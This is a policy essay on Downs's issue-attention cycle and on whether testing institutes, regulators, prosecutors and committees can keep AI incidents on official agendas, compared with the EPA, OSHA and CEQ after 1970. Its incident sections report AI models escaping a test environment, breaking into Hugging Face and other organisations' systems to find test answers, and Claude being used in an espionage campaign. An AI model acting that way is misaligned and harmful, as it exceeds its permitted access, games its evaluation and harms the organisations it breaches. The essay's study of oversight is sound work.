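# Existing AI institutions that could sustain attention after an incident

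## Why public attention to an incident fades

After a disaster, a scandal or an attack, news coverage and public concern usually climb within days and drop within weeks or months. Political scientists call this rise and fall in public attention the issue-attention cycle, a term the American economist Anthony Downs introduced in 1972. Governments work more slowly, and can take years to draft a rule, pass it and enforce it against a company that resists.

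Artificial intelligence (AI) has also had surges of public attention. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its software to run an espionage campaign. In July 2026 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Whether such disclosures have lasting effects depends a good deal on what public bodies do after media coverage declines.

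### Downs's cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argues that the public's sense of crisis over a domestic problem follows its own sequence, and that real conditions explain less of it than one would expect. He used American concern about the environment as his example because it had grown much faster in the preceding years than the environment itself had changed.

The sequence has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and may already alarm experts or interest groups, but most people have not noticed it. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public takes an interest, and cited racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. He called the second stage alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes people aware of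 the problem, and they are both alarmed and confident that society can fix it quickly. Part of that confidence comes from politicians, whom the public presses to claim that every problem has a solution.

In the third stage, more people realise that solving the problem would take not only money but also sacrifices from large groups, because the problem often arises from arrangements that benefit them. Downs's example was the car, which causes congestion and a great deal of smog, but which millions of people keep buying because it lets them get about. The public then moves almost imperceptibly into the fourth stage, a gradual decline of interest. Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, others get bored, and most feel a mixture of these. By then another issue has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery, and its novelty attracts attention.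 Downs therefore had two explanations for the decline, and either could work without the other. People lose interest in the old issue as they realise what solving it would require, and a newer issue would draw them away even if the old one could be solved with little money or sacrifice.

The last stage is the post-problem stage, a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs wrote that any institutions and programmes the government created while interest was high "almost always persist" and often go on having some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal agency created early in President Johnson's War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had left the centre of public debate, but the office was still running and many of its programmes had done well, on far less money than a decisive attack on poverty would have needed. Downs added that problems that have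 been through the cycle almost always get more attention and public effort afterwards than problems the public has yet to discover.

One agency is weak evidence for "almost always". The office was about eight years old when Downs wrote, and he gave no count of agencies that had survived or closed.

He listed three traits that problems going through the cycle generally share. First, only a minority suffers directly, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of the problem. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For example, once riots no longer filled the television news every night, interest in the problems behind them fell sharply.

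All of these are chronic conditions, whereas an AI incident is a single event. In Downs's scheme, the incident corresponds to the dramatic event that opens the second stage. The underlying problem that then passes through the cycle is that outsiders can misuse capable models and developers can lose control of them.

### Public attention and official attention

Official attention, as distinct from public attention, consists of the staff time, documents, hearings, rules and cases that public bodies devote to an issue. Downs wrote mainly about the public, and Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that his article does not make clear whether government acts before or after interest fades. If the public grasps the cost before any law has passed, interest may fade and leave little behind. If the law comes first, the surge of interest has already produced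 programmes and agencies, which "will not automatically self-destruct" when the cost becomes plain.

To test the idea, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organisations between 1933 and mid-1982. They found that this activity also runs in cycles, peaks in the period of greatest public concern or the one just after, and seldom drops back to its old level. They acknowledged that governments can rearrange agencies without changing what the agencies do, and that an agency can change course without being reorganised. A count of organisations therefore shows that a body exists but gives little indication of how hard it works on a given problem.

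Downs had in mind institutions that a surge of public interest creates. The order of events differs again with AI, because several public bodies with duties concerning advanced AI already existed when the incidents of July 2026 became public. Nobody had to win a political fight to create them while the incidents were in the news. These bodies only had to take up the incidents and keep working on them. Can this official attention outlast the public attention that prompted it? The two cases that follow both began with a company's own disclosure but drew very different first responses.

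### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, detected suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days its staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The company disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack roughly thirty targets around the world and got into a small number of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent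 of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack with so little human involvement. These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The label for the hacking group, GTG-1002, has become shorthand for the case.

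Within two weeks of the disclosure, on 26 November, three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives invited Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange, a quantum-security firm, to testify. Their letters, quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the incident "consequential for U.S. homeland security". Two subcommittees held a joint hearing on 17 December, five weeks after the disclosure. The hearing notice, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), allotted three hours for four witnesses to cover quantum technology, AI and cloud computing.

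LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that members concentrated on the Anthropic case, but they had no concrete legislative proposals before them. Logan Graham of Anthropic asked Congress to consider rapid testing of models for capabilities that bear on national security, and a programme for developers to share threat intelligence with government agencies. Andy Ogles, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested a bipartisan working group.

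*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay from Digital Spirits, describes front-page coverage in November, a "sleepy congressional hearing" in December, and an incident "all but forgotten" by the new year. By that account, attention to the incident faded within seven weeks of its disclosure, though this is one AI policy commentator's impression and isn't based on a count of news stories. Interest in the broader subject continued. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that the House Homeland Security Committee had recently held a closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Ogles planned a hearing related to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The committee was still interested in AI and hacking, but its focus had moved from the earlier attack to the new model.

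Public interest declined, as in Downs's fourth stage, without first passing through his third, in which people realize how much a remedy would cost. No bill was under consideration whose costs they could discover. Competition from newer subjects seems to have been enough to cause the decline.

Other incidents never drew a surge of attention. Digital Spirits lists several, the largest of which was a series of attacks on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and stole hundreds of millions of records, including taxpayers' files and the records of domestic violence victims. According to the commentator, the press and policymakers barely responded. In Downs's terms, such cases stayed in the pre-problem stage, known to few people besides specialists.

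### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The operation involved thousands of individual actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and the company did not yet know whose model had carried them out.

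Five days later OpenAI said that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability internally and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests for the test. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just launched, and an even more capable unreleased model. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented cyber incident. On 28 July it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

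More detail followed on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research organisations published technical accounts. Forlini (2026) reported their release in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that the main part was played by the internal research model, which it now described as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and conceded that the models had acted against the goals of their tasks.

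OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The company searched more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and on 30 July disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each responsible for one case. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began the review and suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, had found all three cases by 24 July, and told the organisations concerned on 27 July. The models had treated the real systems as part of a simulated exercise.

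Anthropic's cases were disclosed in July, but the earliest dates from April. It drew no public or official attention for about three months because the company had not yet found it.

Official reactions came from more directions than in 2025, though some of what looked like reaction was already under way. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models and on voluntary incident reporting on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's statement, so he is very unlikely to have written it in response. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. In Brussels, European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before going public. One official, quoted in the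 Indian Express, left open whether the Commission would "need to follow up more formally".

In letters of 3 August, the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all data relevant to the incident. The letters came thirteen days after OpenAI's statement, the same interval as between Anthropic's disclosure of GTG-1002 and the House letters of November 2025. This time law-enforcement officials also acted, and their demand is a preparatory step for a legal case. Digital Spirits suggests that the July incidents may have drawn wide attention partly because they made a good story and partly because the companies stressed their importance.

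Even so, the July incidents have the traits that Downs associated with a fall in interest. Very few people suffered direct harm. The abilities behind the break-ins also have buyers and defenders. Both companies argue that security teams need the same models to protect themselves, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House committee, had said much the same after GTG-1002. The incidents seem to differ from Downs's pattern only in being exciting. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) described events close to science fiction, but such novelty wears off with repetition, and Anthropic disclosed three more cases within ten days of the first admission.

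### The public bodies that could carry on

Six kinds of public body could keep such incidents on official agendas:

- A testing institute, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examines advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel a developer; Anthropic's testing agreements with both are voluntary, according to a witness form that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) published.
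- A report-receiving agency takes in the incident reports that developers must file by law, as the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) does under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI.
- A regulator, such as the AI Office within the European Commission, supervises companies under a statute and can demand information from them.
- A prosecutor, such as a state attorney general, investigates a particular company and can take it to court.
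- A legislative committee questions witnesses in public and drafts bills, on an agenda that its chairman largely sets.
- A task force gathers staff from several agencies for a limited job, like the group on Chinese state-sponsored hacking that a bill described by the House Committee on Homeland Security would place under the federal cybersecurity agency and the FBI.

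## How a standing body keeps an issue active

A standing body, meaning a public organisation with continuing staff and duties, can keep working on an incident long after most people have stopped caring about it. For example, a clerk logs a report because a statute requires it, and an investigator answers a company's lawyers because their letter needs a reply. Five arrangements commonly produce this routine work: compulsory reports, fixed dates, open investigations, rights that outsiders can use against the body, and a budget with staff attached.

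### The five means

When the law requires companies to report incidents, a standing body receives new cases without having to look for them. A legislature orders companies to notify a named authority when certain things happen, as California's SB 53 does for advanced AI. An official records each report, checks whether the law covers the event, and must then act, even if only by asking a question, passing the report to another agency or closing the file. Officials can also count the reports each year and discuss a rise or fall when nothing is in the news. The obvious weakness is that a developer can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. A developer may also decide, honestly or not, that an event falls below the legal threshold. The agency may leave reports unread, or it may have no power to ask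 for more than the company chose to send.

A statute can keep an issue active by setting deadlines, such as requiring an agency to publish a report every January or finish a rule within eighteen months. Legislators set the date while interest is high, and the document comes out later, when interest has probably fallen. Before then, staff have to collect evidence, consult companies and get a superior's signature, so one deadline can create months of work. Publication also gives journalists and legislators a reason to return to the subject. But an agency may face no penalty for missing the deadline, the legislature can postpone it, and officials can meet it by reissuing last year's report with new figures.

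An open investigation concerns a named company and must end in a case, a settlement or a decision to drop the matter. It begins with a complaint, a referral or a news story. Officials tell the company to keep its records, then request documents and ask more questions based on what they receive. The fifteen state attorneys general who told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve its data were at the start of this process.

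Investigations tend to fail by taking too long. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) gives the familiar account of a congressional inquiry, in which a committee run by one party investigates an administration run by the other, the two fight over access to information, and years go by. Its example is an inquiry into misconduct at the US border agency involving a Facebook group called "I'm 10-15". The resulting report indicated that the agency had known of the misconduct for years before the public learned of the group, and had punished it leniently. An investigation can also stay officially open with nobody working on it, so a count of open cases may overstate how much attention they get.

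Outsiders can sometimes make a body act when its officials would rather drop an issue. An injured company, a campaign group or a competitor can file a petition or a lawsuit. If the law is on its side, the body must reply, or a judge sets a deadline for it to act. The outsider must know what happened, be able to pay lawyers for as long as the case lasts, and have legal standing (the right to bring a case, which courts usually limit to those harmed by the inaction). Very few people suffered direct harm from the July 2026 incidents, so very few would have standing. The companies under supervision can also go to court, and they often have more money for it.

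The last means is a budget and staff, which create a group of people whose work depends on the issue remaining somebody's job. Peters and Hogwood describe how this changes later arguments about policy. Once the government runs a programme for a problem, nobody has to establish again that the problem is the government's business. The issue is the agency's core interest, and the agency has resources to promote or resist a change. Its clients may have a right to consultation, and its employees may want to protect their professional standards as well as their jobs. But a legislature can cut the money, managers can move people to a newer subject while the office keeps its name, and employees may end up defending the programme whether or not it does much about the problem.

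The other four means all depend on staff to read the reports, write the document that is due and answer the petition. If staff have no legal duties, a new minister or director can redirect them without asking a legislature.

### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists have studied how Congress supervises agencies more than how agencies supervise companies, but one of their distinctions is useful for both. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), compares two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. This is centralised and takes a lot of resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency on its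 behalf. The rules give them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and make it easier for them to act together. Congress then waits for someone to complain. On this view, a legislature that holds few routine hearings isn't necessarily neglecting its job, since it may have chosen the method that takes fewer resources.

In AI, an institute that tests models works like a patrol, while a reporting duty or a right to petition works like an alarm. Alarms are good at bringing new cases to light, but they do less for an old one, because the complaint has already been made and heard. Patrols continue in quiet months, but they also cost money in those months, which makes them easy to cut when budgets are tight.

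Alarms also work only if legislators respond to them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that legal procedures reduce but don't remove the need for individual legislators to step in, and that researchers know far less about legislators' decisions to do so than about the procedures. According to student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe went further, arguing that legislators worry about oversight only when it can win them votes, so alarms move Congress to act only on agencies that are already getting political attention. If he is right, alarms fail at the stage of Downs's cycle when they would be most useful, after the public has lost interest.

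The evidence on how steadily committees work is mixed. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and that their chairmen also respond to alarms because it looks good to interest groups and constituents. MacDonald (2023) found that one committee devoted less and less of its non-legislative hearing agenda to overseeing agencies, but left open whether other committees had changed in the same way.

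Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable impact on how agencies behave, although Congress is poorly designed to provide oversight. However, committees choose which problems to take up and may prefer ones that an agency can easily fix. Government agencies also depend on Congress for their money, so hearings may have less effect on an AI company.

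### What remains after a surge

*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) explains why official attention comes in bursts. Policymakers have limited time, so they prefer issues on which action seems possible. That depends largely on whether other policymakers are working on them too. A school shooting may change people's expectations about who will join a campaign without changing their opinions of guns. Each new participant makes the issue look more promising to the next. The same reasoning suggests that attention can collapse quickly, since each departure makes staying look less worthwhile.

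Governments usually create or reorganise institutions during bursts of public concern. Baumgartner and Jones write that these institutions "do not disappear when public concern dies away" and may be the most important legacy of the period. The institutions' rules stay in force, including rules about who may take part in decisions and which information an agency's leaders must consider first. An official can follow such a rule without working out whether others are still interested.

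They also describe two drawbacks. The first is that designers usually give an institution only one part of a complicated problem. A welfare agency, for example, mainly distributes aid to poor people, so a radically different approach to poverty would fall outside its mandate. Similarly, an AI office set up after a series of break-ins might still be processing break-ins when the most serious harm was coming from something else. The second drawback is that a stable institution can protect existing policy from change. Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly when a small group controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that such monopolies can keep a policy area stagnant for long periods. An issue can therefore have a staff, a budget and regular meetings for decades while policy barely changes.

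Baumgartner and Jones make this case mainly by argument and example. Peters and Hogwood's earlier count of the federal organisations that were founded, closed or replaced provides a rough test. They took their data from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, and counted a replacement, or "succession", when one or more new organisations took over similar problems or clients. They counted organisations instead of measuring budgets because a budget can grow without anyone paying attention, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit, but someone has to decide to found or close an office. They sorted these events by decade and by policy area, using fifteen areas and a remainder, and compared the results with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

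Some areas peaked much more sharply than others. Two-thirds of all changes in environmental organisations came in the 1970s, while the busiest decade for natural resources accounted for only 29 per cent of changes in that area. After a peak, governments mostly reworked what they had already built. In commerce, successions rose from 38 per cent of events in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the twelve areas that the polls covered, and in the following decade in four more. It peaked earlier only in social welfare.

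Peters and Hogwood report that in five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They took this as support for Downs's claim that problems get more public effort once they have been through the cycle.

Their own counts make the finding look weaker than that. Transport barely changed, with 19 or 20 events in each decade before its peak and 22 in the decade after. Education is among the five, but its busiest decade was the 1970s, so its "after" period is really its peak. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but isn't among the five. It had 16 events in the 1930s, and 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after the peak. Of these topics, only welfare, defence and international affairs rose clearly. Defence went from 13 events in the 1930s to 81 in the 1950s, but the Korean War and the Cold War are at least as likely to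 explain that rise as any lasting effect of an earlier surge of interest.

The study is also too coarse to judge an incident over months. An office founded in 1971 and ignored from 1973 would look the same in its data as one that worked hard until the end of the decade.

### Reassurance, competition and new incidents

Founding an agency may itself reduce the pressure for action. The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued this in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), which distinguishes between an interest in resources and an interest in symbols suggesting that somebody has dealt with a threat. A worried public can't easily check whether a new regulator protects it, so the regulator's existence is enough to calm it. Meanwhile, small, organised groups with precise information keep pursuing the money and freedom of action at stake. In a passage from his 1964 book, which the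 economist Arnold Kling quotes in Econlib's *a must read* (2010), Edelman argues that regulatory statutes reassure voters and so let organised groups claim more than they could have without them. If he is right, an agency that reassures the public without protecting it is worse for the public than no agency.

Edelman (1973) argues in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that symbolic reassurance works when anxiety is widespread and issues are too ambiguous and complex for people to judge results. Consumers who would protest if a gas company simply raised its prices tend to accept the same rise from a public utilities commission. Laws against pollution bring people worried about ecological catastrophe "reassurance and a sense of victory", although it is usually far from clear that there is the money or the will to enforce them. Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people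 who believe in them, so officials needn't be lying.

The safety of advanced AI models seems to fit both conditions, since few people can tell whether a testing programme makes these models safer. Edelman also argues that ineffective regulators survive because politicians still win votes by supporting them, so an agency's survival is weak evidence that it does its job.

Handing a problem to an agency can also move the decisions out of public view. Lavertu (2013) discusses the suggestion that Congress left many decisions on US financial reform to agencies because the finance industry wanted this, expecting to have more influence once the public stopped paying attention. Lavertu adds that if the industry expected public attention to last, it might prefer a detailed statute that left officials little discretion. A company's preference would therefore depend partly on how soon it expects the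 public to lose interest.

Industry resistance is some evidence that an agency is more than symbolic. When Kling applied Edelman's argument to the new US consumer finance agency and Elizabeth Warren's role in it, a reader replied on Econlib that if her leading it would be a purely symbolic victory, it was hard to see why financial interests were fighting her. Another reader suggested that the fight might also be for show. Resistance is therefore most convincing when it harms the company, for example through years of litigation or having to withdraw a product. Edelman's cases also came largely from price regulation, and he accepted that people can see for themselves when many government actions help or hurt them.

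The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) give a reason to expect less even from a sincere agency. In their model, social problems compete for scarce public attention in the media and other arenas. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to stay in it, so new definitions of a problem keep replacing older ones. The House Homeland Security Committee's shift in attention from the 2025 espionage campaign to Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, fits this pattern.

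A public body with a dozen investigators can also run only so many cases, and an urgent new duty may make last year's incident its lowest priority without anyone deciding to abandon it. The model of issues competing for limited attention has trouble explaining why some stay prominent for years. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, ask how any one issue could dominate the news if the competition is so intense. They see the same problem in accounts like Downs's, in which an issue passes through a fixed series of stages.

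A simpler explanation is that an issue stays on official agendas because new incidents keep happening. Peters and Hogwood distinguished attention cycles that begin with events such as wars and energy crises from those that begin with political priorities, and remarked that World War II could not be expected to fade as it went through the cycle. In July 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic made a total of four disclosures in two weeks. If incidents continue at close to that rate, committees will hold hearings whether or not a permanent AI office exists. If one does exist, it would get credit for attention that the incidents produced.

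This explanation is hard to separate from the first of the five means, because a reporting duty exists partly to reveal incidents that would otherwise stay hidden. An institution supplies the new incident when it learns of an event through a compulsory report and then makes it public, but not when it reads about the event in a newspaper. European officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public in July, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies would have published as much with no regulator to brief.

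### Telling the explanations apart

Quiet periods, with no major new incident and little news coverage, are the most informative about what sustains official attention. If standing duties sustain it, work on the old incident should continue and follow dates set by law and the steps of a case. If new incidents sustain it, that work should drop off and recover only when something else goes wrong. On Edelman's account, the agency should keep publishing while bills, petitions and hostile questions from outside stop, and companies should see little reason to resist. On Hilgartner and Bosk's, work on the incident should shrink when the same body takes on another urgent subject, even if the original problem is unsolved.

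Comparing governments would also help, because officials in Brussels, Washington and the American states deal with the same companies and incidents but have different powers. But a government that sets up a strong AI regulator probably cared more about AI already, so the comparison would need to look at how much each government was doing before the incident.

Six, twelve and twenty-four months after an incident are practical times for measurement. By six months, the first surge of coverage has usually passed. By twelve, most annual reports and budgets have come out once. Twenty-four months is long enough for some investigations to finish and for an election or a change of leadership to have tested the body. The table lists what an outsider could check, mostly from public records.

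| Means | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | The body has recorded the incident and asked the company for more | It has published a count or summary of reports | A report has led to an order, a referral or a changed rule |
| Fixed dates | Work has begun on the next document due | The document is out and discusses the incident | A second edition or a finished rule has followed |
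| Open investigation | Officials have made a formal demand for documents | They have taken a new step in the past three months | They have published an outcome, or can show recent work |
| Outsiders' rights | Someone has filed a petition or complaint | The body has answered it | A court or the body has decided it |
| Budget and staff | Named staff are working on the incident | The next budget keeps their posts | Staff numbers are above the level before the incident |

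Anyone using these measures should also record the volume of news coverage and the number of new incidents over the same periods, because either could explain an agency's activity. They should also note whether a step was already under way before the incident became public, as Senator Warner's July bill almost certainly was.

The espionage case shows why a measure should track the particular incident as well as the general subject. The six-month mark came in May 2026 and the twelve-month mark in November, so the House hearing of December 2025 was too early to count. The committee's later briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI shows continuing interest in AI and hacking, but it counts as work on the 2025 attack only if members used it to pursue what happened in that attack. For the July 2026 incidents, the six-month mark falls in January 2027, so letters and hearings from the autumn of 2026 can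 show only that official attention lasted the first few months.

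## The agencies founded in 1970

The AI bodies are too new to have been through many years of public indifference. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which date from the American environmental and safety laws of 1970, are old enough to have done so. Polls, budgets and court records from the following decade can be used to compare what the public cared about with what officials did.

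### Where the three bodies came from

Congress created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) through the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. An oil spill off Santa Barbara and a fire on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River had made national news the year before. CEQ is a small body in the president's office that advises on environmental policy and oversees the rule that federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their projects.

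Nixon created EPA through a reorganisation plan rather than a statute of its own. He sent the plan to Congress on 9 July 1970, using a power that let presidents rearrange the executive branch unless Congress objected. In his message, reprinted in EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), he argued that federal environmental work had grown up piecemeal and that only a reorganisation could protect land, water and air together. The plan took effect on 2 December and moved existing offices into one agency, along with their staff and legal duties. Responsibility for water pollution came from the Interior Department, air pollution and solid waste from the health department, pesticides from several departments, and radiation standards mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission.

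According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Congress did not ratify the plan as law until 1984. By then the agency's existence depended less on the plan than on the pollution statutes Congress had ordered it to carry out. The most important early statute was the Clean Air Act Amendments, signed on 31 December 1970, four weeks after EPA opened.

OSHA was established under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 29 December 1970. Trade unions had campaigned for the act, and its supporters in Congress cited an estimate of more than 14,000 deaths a year from workplace accidents. The agency opened in the Labor Department in April 1971, and the department's small Bureau of Labor Standards supplied its first staff.

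### Polls, money and staff after 1970

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should concentrate on. Only 17 per cent chose reducing air and water pollution. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 per cent did, and pollution ranked second, three points behind crime. These figures come from a review of a decade of polls, published in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

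Gallup apparently did not ask the question again in the next few years, so there is no figure from those years to compare directly with the 53 per cent. The best evidence of decline comes from another pollster, Harris, which asked people, without offering a list, to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the next president or Congress to deal with. Pollution dropped sharply after 1970 and had largely disappeared from the answers by 1977, when most people named the cost of living or unemployment. The review attributed this to other issues becoming more important and to people's tendency to name whatever is in the news. Apart from an occasional oil spill, the environment had not been covered prominently since 1972.

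People had stopped bringing up pollution unprompted, but they still expressed concern when pollsters asked about it directly. The share who told Harris that air pollution was a "very serious" problem rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in the autumn of 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In 1977, 68 per cent said they would rather pay higher prices and taxes to protect the environment than pay less and have more pollution, up from 60 per cent two years earlier. Support was weaker when pollsters named a specific sacrifice. When asked to choose between greatly reducing pollution and expanding production and jobs, 29 per cent chose less pollution and 42 per cent chose jobs.

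The table shows some of these answers alongside EPA's budget, its staff, and some of its main steps on lead, the pollutant discussed below. The budget and staff numbers are EPA's own historical figures and cover fiscal years, which ended in June until 1976.

| Year | Polls | Budget | Staff | Action on lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 53% put pollution among the top three problems | $1.0bn | 4,084 | Congress authorises limits on fuel additives |
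| 1973 | 34% call air pollution very serious | $2.4bn | 9,077 | Rules on unleaded and leaded petrol |
| 1975 | 60% would pay more to protect the environment | $0.7bn | 10,438 | EPA defends its petrol rules in court |
| 1976 | 66% call air pollution very serious | $0.8bn | 9,481 | EPA lists lead under a court order |
| 1977 | 68% would pay more to protect the environment | $2.8bn | 11,315 | EPA proposes an air standard |
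| 1978 | No comparable figure | $5.5bn | 11,986 | EPA issues the standard |

The budget column is a poor measure of EPA's effort because it includes large, irregular grants to cities for building sewage plants. Staff numbers are steadier. They grew from 5,744 in 1971 to more than twice that in 1978, with one dip in 1976.

Official attention therefore grew during years when few Americans named pollution as a problem without prompting. Some of that growth was a delayed result of the surge, since Congress passed the air law in 1970 and a water law in 1972, and the agency needed years to hire people to carry them out. But Congress also passed laws on drinking water in 1974 and on toxic chemicals and hazardous waste in 1976, after coverage had declined. Downs expected in 1972 that concern about the environment would fade more slowly than concern about most problems, and he seems to have been right.

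The evidence only partly supports Edelman's idea that a new agency calms the public. Resources compared earlier polls with its own later survey and found that the share of people who saw at least some progress against pollution rose from 50 per cent in 1972 to 59 per cent in 1976 and 72 per cent in the later survey. Reassurance could explain that rise. But the people who saw progress also called pollution more serious and were more willing to pay for reducing it, which is harder to explain that way.

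### Deadlines, reports and the right to sue

Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 so that one decision by EPA would set off a long series of others. The sections on national air standards, which the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train* (1976) quotes at length, set out these steps:

1. EPA puts a pollutant on a list because it harms health or welfare and comes from many or varied sources.
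2. Within 12 months EPA publishes the scientific evidence, called air quality criteria, and at the same time proposes a national standard, a limit on how much of the pollutant outdoor air may contain.
3. Within 90 days of the proposal EPA issues the final standard.
4. Within nine months of that, each state submits a plan for meeting it.
5. Within four months EPA accepts or rejects the plan, and if a state has no acceptable plan EPA has to write one.
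6. Within three years of the plan's approval the air meets the standard set to protect health. EPA can allow up to two more years in limited circumstances.

Together, the steps commit officials to more than five years of work after a pollutant goes on the list, whether or not pollution is in the news.

EPA often missed its statutory deadlines. The water law of 1972 gave it deadlines for limiting what each industry could discharge. *The Environmental Protection Agency* (Thomasian, Rubin and Hoffman, 1983), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that EPA missed them, environmental groups sued, and a settlement in 1976 set new ones. Congress wrote parts of the settlement into a law of 1977, EPA missed those deadlines too, and in August 1982 a court set another series. By the end of that year, the agency had issued final rules for 12 of 28 industries. Although EPA kept missing the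 deadlines, they gave outsiders specific grounds to go to court every few years.

Citizen suits gave them the right to do so. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets private citizens and groups ask a federal district court to order EPA to carry out a duty that the Act makes compulsory. Plaintiffs cannot use it to challenge the wisdom of a choice that the law leaves to the agency. Almost every dispute therefore begins with whether "shall" in a particular clause creates a duty.

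Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that plans a major project with significant environmental effects must first publish a study of them, called an environmental impact statement. The agencies proposing the projects write the statements, so the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) needs few staff for this. The process starts again with each new road, dam or pipeline that needs federal approval. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that judges could enforce it. The duty is only procedural, however, so an agency that has honestly described the damage may still go ahead.

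CEQ also published an annual report on the environment. The 1983 budget office paper cites the reports for 1975 and 1978, using the second as its source on the most common water pollutants, so people were still reading the series well after the surge. It ended in the late 1990s, and neither the air nor the water programme depended on it.

### The lead case

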